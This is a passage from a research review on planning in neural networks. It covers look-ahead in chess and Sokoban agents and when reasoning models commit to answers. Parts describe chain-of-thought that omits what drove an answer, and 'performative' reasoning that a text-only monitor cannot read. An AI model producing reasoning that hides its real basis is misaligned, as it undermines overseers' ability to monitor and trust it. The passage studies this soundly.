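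Results on ordinary sentences are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models were slightly better at choosing "an", while tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". They suggest that the "an" task resembles ordinary training text, whereas the "is" task requires arithmetic, which tuning emphasises. In Maar and colleagues' experiment, steering worked better in tuned models on neutral questions but showed no clear pattern on suggestive ones.

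### Does next-token training reward planning?

In basic training, a model always predicts the next token of a real text from the real tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing, because the correct text replaces whatever the model would have written. For a prompt p and a correct response r_1, r_2, and so on, training maximises

Σ_i log P(r_i | p, r_1, …, r_{i−1})

If a model in training wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized for that one token, but the training text then supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. A model can still reduce its errors on "an" by representing the noun early, but the gain is small, and they suspect that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to improve.

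Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to look ahead at all. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections and the end point of one path, and has to write that path starting from the centre. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to choose the path that leads to the given end point. It could identify that path by working back from the end point.

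During training, however, the correct first step is already in the text when the model predicts the second. The model can find each later step by looking up the previous one in the list, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only training on the first step can teach it to work backwards, and the model gets that step right only if it performs the whole chain of lookups correctly. With C possible operations at each of l steps, it would have to search through C^l combinations without any feedback for getting part of the chain right.

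The researchers trained two transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs with d paths they were right about 1/d of the time, the same as picking a path at random. Given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path in reverse learned the task easily. Hiding the correct answer during training, so that the model had to predict every step from the graph alone, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

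The architecture does not seem to be the obstacle. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that models of this type can in principle represent a solution, but leaves open whether they could learn it through teacher forcing. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy with a method that trains a model to predict its own next internal state. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had models feed their internal states back in for several steps before writing certain tokens, and trained those steps to predict the tokens to come. Models trained this way did much better on mazes, Sudoku and a test of logical reasoning than models trained in the ordinary way.

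It is less clear how far the problem extends to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a novel that presents a conflict, a backstory, and then a resolution that depends on the backstory. They conjecture that a model might learn to write the resolution from what precedes it without ever learning that an author has to invent the backstory first. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simpler creative tasks, such as naming two siblings before their parent, where it helps to choose the parent first. But the star graph puts all the difficulty into one token, whereas ordinary text usually gives a model many partial clues to what is coming. Ordinary text also contains many small cases like "an accountant", where looking ahead helps immediately.

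The training objective may matter less on other tasks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compared models trained to predict one token with models trained to predict several. It compressed their activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes from before the output contained about the codes for later tokens. Training to predict several tokens made the models only modestly less short-sighted.

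Reinforcement learning has a model write its own response and rewards the result, so a bad first step can spoil the rest. Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that models trained this way face more pressure to plan. The comparisons between base and tuned models do not test this, because instruction tuning often includes imitating written examples, which is also teacher forcing. The choice of reinforcement learning method may also matter. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that Q-learning can preserve a variety of correct answers better than the more widely used policy gradient.

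There is still little evidence about planning over longer horizons. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) examined Llama and Qwen models as they generated random sequences. The models' activations held much less information about items further ahead, though the amount grew as the context lengthened. A longer context can also make the next items easier to predict, so the increase may not reflect planning. Ma and Rui's causal experiments on larger models covered only couplets. Hanna and Ameisen's feature experiments on ordinary sentences used models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Nainani and colleagues' work on code used models of up to 2 billion. Repeating these tests on today's leading models would not settle the conjecture about reinforcement learning, because those models are both larger and more heavily trained with it. A clearer test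 would be to follow one model through reinforcement learning and check whether its noun features begin to influence earlier words.

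## Do game-playing networks look several moves ahead?

Most plans that researchers have found in language models reach only as far as the next word or rhyme. Games allow a stricter test because a good plan in a game has several steps, each dependent on the last. Chess has two further advantages over language, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). Researchers can list every legal move, and they can use a strong chess program to find the best one. They therefore know which future moves to look for before they examine the network.

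### Two turns ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Leela normally explores continuations with a separate search program, but the researchers left this out and studied only the network, a transformer that receives one position and gives a probability to every legal move. It does this in a single pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. Without the search program, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

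Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on their squares. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate from h4. The researchers counted each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. If Leela looks ahead, its activation at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

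Many good chess moves are obvious without any look-ahead. To avoid these, the researchers took 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move and discarded the ones that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500. For each puzzle they then looked for a small change to the board, such as an added or missing piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move:

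log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The researchers compared this with whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move. That lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

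One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Cutting this link, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow how particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square. Interventions of this kind lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The rook is not yet on that square, so the network seems to be computing what the rook would attack from there.

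Finally, they trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = h_yᵀ · Uᵀ · V · h_t + c

where h_y is the activation at y, h_t is the activation at the landing square of the first move, and U, V and c are learned. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. The probe therefore needs something Leela has learned, though it may still have worked out the third move itself.

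Together, the experiments are good evidence of backward planning, since information tied to a later move helps select an earlier one. They can't show that the same representation goes on to produce the later move, because this version of Leela computes each move using only the current board. They also cover only 2.5% of the original puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles covered, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

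### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the seventh move, the player's fourth turn. A probe could still find that move's landing square, but only slightly better than on an untrained network. How much a future move mattered depended on the pattern of landing squares. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed on a different square. It responded to this pattern at moves three to five as well as one to three, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, however, no single head had much effect.

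Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Both lines therefore seem to influence the choice, but this doesn't show that Leela compares them. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one move less likely makes the other more likely even if Leela scores each line separately.

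A newer version of Leela shows a similar separation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the combined set appeared in both lists. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning, but it could also result from the network's design. Leela scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends, so the features might be largely separate even if the network judged moves without following any line of play.

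One of their examples is hard to reconcile with a careful search. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela slightly preferred a different move, a pawn capture. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, and when they left the pawn in place but suppressed a feature that detects it.

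| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A player who had worked out that the queen move ends the game would not care about the g2 pawn. Lin and colleagues attribute the hesitation to an exaggerated concern with defence.

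### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such failures are common. They adapted the logit lens to Leela and identified 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. In these "forgotten" puzzles, the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described still seemed to work. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and the link in layer 12 still affected the correct move's probability.

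The late layers tended to replace these solutions with safer moves. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions had been forgotten. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before, so the steering did more than push it towards reckless moves.

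Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues compared this estimate after the correct move with the estimate after the move Leela had chosen. The estimate was higher after the correct move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. In these puzzles at least, the network either did not make that comparison within its single pass or did not use the result.

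### Search or familiar patterns?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that Leela works through future moves. In an online exchange, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, one participant argues that the answer depends on how Leela got its information about those moves. Leela may have learned that a knight often belongs on g6 when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The rook's later move is part of this pattern, so the square h4 would matter even if Leela never worked out the sequence.

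Another participant replies that the difference is one of degree. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares or in a slightly more general form. At the far end, it would assemble the sequence from reusable parts, such as where a rook can go from any given square. The piece-movement heads suggest that Leela does some of this. But Cruz concludes that his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

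Unfamiliar positions should help to distinguish a general procedure from memorised patterns, because only the procedure should still work there. The results are mixed. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer trained to imitate chess moves. It followed the rules even in positions very unlike its training data, but only partly adapted its strategy to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Against people on Lichess it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess, though it compared less well with engines that search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a larger drop for a 270-million-parameter network, from a rating of 2750 in ordinary chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. Neither study tested Leela. A network could also play badly in an unfamiliar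 position because it follows a line of moves correctly but misjudges the resulting position.

### Changing a route in Sokoban

Researchers have come closer to seeing how a network produces its plan in Sokoban, a game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator to try out moves. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations forward from one step to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each action.

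Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard for planning than most studies of language models do. The agent has to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on the result. They first trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet did far better than probes that received the board itself. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

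The researchers then tried to change the agent's route. They designed 25 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route and 25 where it could push a box along a short or a long route, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the first step at the start of the long route. When they changed the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when walking and 80.6% when pushing the box. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The researchers kept adding the "never" direction throughout, so the agent may have been avoiding a blocked route at each step instead of following a new plan from the start. But in the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed.

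Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success with any one of the three alternative directions counts. Changes that would obviously trap a box seemed less likely to work. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, far less often than in the specially designed levels, probably because the box's route determines the agent's path whenever the agent is pushing a box.

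### How the network builds its route

Researchers can read the network's plan without a probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, a high number marks part of a future path. For instance, a high number in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

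The weights between the channels show how a path grows. A much simplified update for the "right" channel R at square x is

new R(x) = f(a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) − wall(x) − c · D(x))

Here x − 1 and x + 1 are the squares to the left and right, D is the "down" channel, and f keeps the result within limits. The weight a extends a path forwards from a box, and b extends one backwards from a target. A wall makes the value negative, and b passes this value back along the path, erasing the steps that led to the wall. The weight c makes different directions at the same square suppress each other.

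In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This network therefore holds alternatives and selects one, but it selects by strength of activation, and the activations don't record a route's length. The network usually selects short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent choose a longer one.

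The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It found no representation of each plan's value, and the time the network needed did not track the work done by a standard search algorithm. The later analysis supports a middle position, in which the network develops competing routes and abandons those that fail, but doesn't complete each plan, score it and choose the one with the highest score.

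Familiarity with particular layouts doesn't explain this well, because the network applies the same local rules to every square. It had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. Nobody has yet described the mechanism in Leela in comparable detail.

### Why extra time helps

Each update extends a path by only a few squares, so planning a long route takes several updates. In the 2024 study, making the agent wait six steps before it could move raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Waiting gave the agent time to extend its plan far enough ahead to avoid this mistake.

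The agent also gains computing time by walking in circles, even though training penalised every step. Most of these detours begin within the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan's accuracy improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during a detour, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other episodes. Forcing the agent to wait six steps eliminated about 75% of the early detours, so most of them probably served a purpose. The detours resemble the pause before a person starts a difficult sentence, but here researchers could watch the plan develop during the delay.

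### From games to language

Some of these methods should work on language models. Researchers could choose problems that a weaker model fails and look for small prompt changes that only the stronger model responds to. The results are harder to transfer. Nainani and colleagues describe the work on Leela and Sokoban as specific to its tasks and limited to looking a fixed number of moves ahead.

Plans in both games also have an obvious location, since a future move involves particular squares, whereas a language model has no equivalent place for a sentence it hasn't written. Leela learned to reproduce the choices of a search program, and this training rewards internal substitutes for search more directly than next-token training does. Jenner and colleagues say that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. The Sokoban network can also keep extending a route by running the same layers again,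 which an ordinary transformer can't do within one token.

The finding most likely to carry over to language models is that a network can compute an answer and then not output it. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which language models' middle layers contained a correct answer that later layers replaced, for instance when the prompt included false examples. So finding a plan in a language model would not guarantee that the model will follow it.

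Researchers have also begun to look for planned actions in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it chose among four actions at each step. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the best probe predicted the next action 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For predicting sequences of five or more actions, activations from before the reasoning were more informative than those from after it. The model may have represented a rough route from the start, but a probe with several layers could also have computed part of the route itself.

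The agent in that study had a known goal, as Leela and the Sokoban network do. A language model usually takes its goal from the prompt, and may combine it with goals acquired in training. Many different continuations can serve the same goal, and no engine can determine which is best. Researchers therefore have to guess the model's goal before they can look for the steps towards it, and if they guess wrong, they could miss a plan that is there.

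## Does written reasoning show when a model settled on its answer?

A model that writes out its reasoning may settle on an answer long before stating it. The answer can be thousands of tokens ahead, much further than "rabbit" or "accountant", so an early decision could be planning on a longer scale. Researchers look for such decisions by interrupting the reasoning or reading the activations, then comparing the result with what the model has written so far. They find that models often have an answer to an easy question before they write any reasoning, but usually need at least part of the reasoning for a hard one.

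### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Early research on faithfulness focused more on what written reasoning leaves out than on when the model settles on its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used worked examples in the prompt to bias models towards certain answers. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the models' written reasoning did not always match what had driven their answers. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted errors and found that this could lower accuracy, so the answers depended on at least some of the text. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues turned to models trained to reason at length. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) cites their work as evidence that these models, too, can change their answer because of a hint and never mention it.

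In the 2025 study that found the plan for "rabbit", Anthropic's researchers traced how a hint can shape a model's reasoning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked this out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. The attribution graph showed that features for the hinted 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 together produced 0.8. Suppressing these features moved the model away from 0.8, and whenever the researchers changed the hinted answer, the reasoning led to the new one. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, changing the hint made no difference.

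This is a clear case of backward planning, because a representation of the final answer determined an earlier step. But the prompt supplied the answer, and the researchers had chosen the problem with this result in mind. The example therefore doesn't show how often models work backwards from answers they reach themselves.

### Three ways to date an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science problems.

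- **Forced answering:** the researchers cut the reasoning off, make the model start its answer at once, and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- **A text-only monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the reasoning so far and names the answer that the first model seems to have reached. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself and to give no prediction when in doubt.
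- **An attention probe:** a trained classifier reads one layer's activations at every token so far and learns which tokens matter most.

In its simplest form, an attention probe computes

p = softmax(W · Σ_j a_j · h_j + b)

where h_j is the activation at token j and a_j is the weight that the probe gives to it. On R1, the best attention probe averaged 88% accuracy over all positions in the MMLU responses. A linear probe that read one token at a time managed 32%, hardly better than chance. The model evidently doesn't keep a readable copy of its answer at every token.

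On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA, the accuracy of all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing as if the question were open. In one example, the probe was over 90% confident of R1's answer to a question about the term "New World Order" before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

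To measure this, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, divided the reasoning into twentieths, and averaged

| slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy |

They repeated the calculation with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
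| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A high score means the monitor is improving faster than the probe, which has little room left to improve. A score near zero means both improve at about the same rate, as they should if the text reveals the answer as it develops. But the score measures how fast the gap between them closes, not how wide it is, so a model that stayed equally far ahead of its text throughout would also score zero. R1's low score on GPQA isn't misleading, because the gap itself was also smaller there.

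The monitor's instructions probably widen the gap because they keep it from trying the question itself. If it could, it might often predict the model's answer to an easy question before reading any reasoning. The experiment shows that the answer has not yet appeared in the text, but it doesn't show that only the activations could reveal it.

Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. The researchers tested smaller Qwen2.5-based models trained on R1's outputs. In the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe could detect almost nothing at the start of an MMLU question, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

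### When the model changes its mind

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Such remarks would be mere habit if models made them just as often when they were already sure. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark every step at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. In the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, there were 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

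According to the paper's abstract, changes of direction occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The figures support a weaker claim, since R1 still expressed doubt nearly half as often in responses where the probe detected no large shift as in those where it did. The timing is also unclear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA, and GPT-OSS sometimes seemed to reconsider before the shift. These results depended on the window size and the threshold for counting a shift.

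One example is more persuasive than the averages. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1's reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. The text reflected a real change in the model's answer, and stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong one.

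### The sentence that settles the answer

Forced answering can also locate a commitment point within a single chain of thought. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, interrupted three open models after every sentence of their reasoning, on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA. Each time they closed the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence p in its answer. They place the commitment point at the sentence with the largest rise:

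i* = the sentence i for which p_i − p_{i−1} is greatest

If a model's confidence in its answer is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.15, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.92 after successive sentences, it commits to that answer at the third sentence. The jump was usually clear in 3,119 responses to mathematics problems by the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, where the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

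The largest jump isn't necessarily the last change of answer. The paper also defines p in two ways, as confidence in whichever answer the model currently favours and as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, a jump in confidence in a wrong answer could count as commitment. This must have been rare, though, because after the jump the forced answer was nearly always the final one, and confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its final level.

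Models settled on their answers at very different points. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 typically reached its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the test, while GPT-OSS took 43% to 68%. The wording did not show when this happened. Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after a model had settled on its answer as before.

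### Corrupting the numbers

Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text on each side of the commitment point affects the answer. They took GPT-OSS's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, changed a random 20% of the numbers by between 1 and 5, and made the model answer. The model gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed numbers up to the commitment point, and in 95% when they changed only later ones. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

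The two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. In the first, the researchers removed everything after the commitment point, so the model had no later text to help it recover. In the second, the model still had all the sound reasoning that had led to the answer. Corrupting the early numbers while keeping the later text would be a fairer comparison. The later text also has some effect, since the model gave the same answer in only 72% of runs even though everything up to the commitment point was intact.

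Garcia points out another problem with tests of this kind, because solutions to school mathematics problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When he corrupted the last third of such solutions, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When he removed only the answer line before corrupting them, accuracy fell by just 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the final steps came from the stated answer. In the GPT-OSS experiment, the sentence at the commitment point may often state the answer or a number very close to it. If so, some of the damage from early corruption could come from altering that number.

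### Does the question create the answer?

Forced answering measures the answer a model would give if it had to stop reasoning, which may not be one it has settled on. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their added sentence pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning.

Interrupting a model can also hide an answer it could have given earlier. Dalton stopped versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at successive points while they added four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the right total before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. They could presumably still have given the total during that drop, but a model interrupted halfway through a column of figures may give the partial result it has just written. Under a strict definition, a response reaches commitment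 once the model's answer when interrupted is right and stays right at every later interruption. At most 18.8% of responses in any condition had done so by the halfway point.

Nor can researchers avoid the problem by letting the model continue from the middle of its reasoning. If it always picks the most likely token, it will simply write the same text again and reach the same answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, instead compared how likely the two possible verdicts would be at each token, without making the model write either:

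δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Here P(yes) is the probability of a complete phrase giving that verdict. The researchers counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% confidence, and did not switch sides before the verdict appeared. In short tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers was even, Qwen3-4B committed an average of 17 to 31 tokens before giving its verdict. This test is less intrusive than forcing an answer, but its result still depends on which phrases the researchers choose to compare.

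Probe results are open to a different doubt, because a probe may predict the answer that the question makes likely or detect an option the model is merely about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested the second possibility with puzzles in which the reasoning names several candidates. They trained separate probes on Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, while the other identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision could therefore be detecting the next few words.

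This explanation doesn't seem to account for the MMLU results. Han and colleagues used an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, and could do so before the model had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it can't have been solving the questions by itself. The model had at least a strong inclination towards its eventual answer, though it could still have changed.

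### Difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends mainly on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues think the model family matters more. Part of the disagreement comes from how Scalena and colleagues filtered their data. They dropped every response to a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, along with those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning in these cases, so excluding them makes an effect of difficulty much harder to detect.

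When timing is measured as a percentage of the reasoning, it also depends on how much a model writes after finding its answer. Suppose two models both need 500 tokens to find an answer, then one writes another 500 tokens of checks and the other writes 2,500. The first commits at 50% of its reasoning and the second at 17%. Some of the difference between GPT-OSS and Gemma may therefore come from how much they write after finding an answer. Gemma's commitment point on AIME is also less certain than the others, because the researchers had to discard 57% of its 90 responses when different answers began with the same token.

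Model family also mattered in the earlier study, where GPT-OSS scored 0.227 on GPQA and R1 scored 0.012. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, covering nine open models and seven sets of problems. It used the logit lens to estimate when each model favoured the correct answer, and checked at each step whether this matched what the text had revealed. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement varied greatly between sets of problems, but the study found no significant difference among the four main models.

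Difficulty alone doesn't explain this variation. Agreement was fairly high on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and lowest on a planning task that one model got right 98% of the time. On another set, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897, from smallest to largest. Neither difficulty nor model family would predict that pattern, so the measure itself may be erratic.

The most consistent finding is that answers appear early when a model can do without written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict the answers of five small models before the models had written anything. The probes were almost perfect on questions about anachronisms and social situations, scoring 0.988 or more on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They scored between 0.688 and 0.878 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. Difficulty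 in this sense depends on the model as well as the question, so both studies could be right.

### Reasoning that does real work

Garcia offers some of the best evidence that the text before a model commits to an answer contributes to that answer. He used 60 invented problems whose worked solutions set out the relevant quantities at the start and never restated the final answer. He kept only problems that models usually got wrong from the question alone. Corrupting the first third of the solution lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points. The model could not have copied a stated answer, so it must have used the early steps to find one. When models wrote their own reasoning, fewer than 5% of their answers were fixed early.

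Wrong reasoning can also lead a model to miss an answer it would otherwise get right. Dalton found ten sums that two versions of Olmo 3 both solved without reasoning, but that the earlier version had once got wrong when it wrote out its reasoning. When given that written reasoning, the earlier version repeated the wrong total on all ten sums and the later version on seven. The sample is small, and the reasoning may have included the wrong total, but the result still shows that a model's final answer can differ from the one it could have given at the start.

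Models' temporary guesses suggest that they are trying out real alternatives. When Scalena and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS before its commitment point, it was sometimes confident of an answer that it later dropped. Responses with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. When the model attempted the same mathematics problem several times, most of its temporary guesses recurred, which would be unlikely if they were random noise from the interruptions.

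### Why continue after the answer is settled?

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the commitment point "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Li and colleagues similarly found that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the text of steps at which the model's preference had already stabilised. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

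But a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. Adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total is the same, because it could have been different. Researchers identify the commitment point only after seeing the whole response. If a late check had overturned the answer, they would normally have placed the commitment point after that check. In the Python example, a researcher who saw only the first 37 steps might have concluded that R1 had already committed and that the rest would be for show. The finding that reasoning after commitment doesn't change the answer therefore follows partly from how researchers define commitment.

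A better test would introduce a mistake at the commitment point, let the model continue freely, and count how often it recovers. Models clearly miss some mistakes. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that in 33.8% of wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and never changed it. Because the study covered only wrong final answers, it can't show how many early mistakes the model corrected.

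Scalena and colleagues suggest that text written after the model settles on its answer could still adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question, but their method measures neither effect.

### Stopping early

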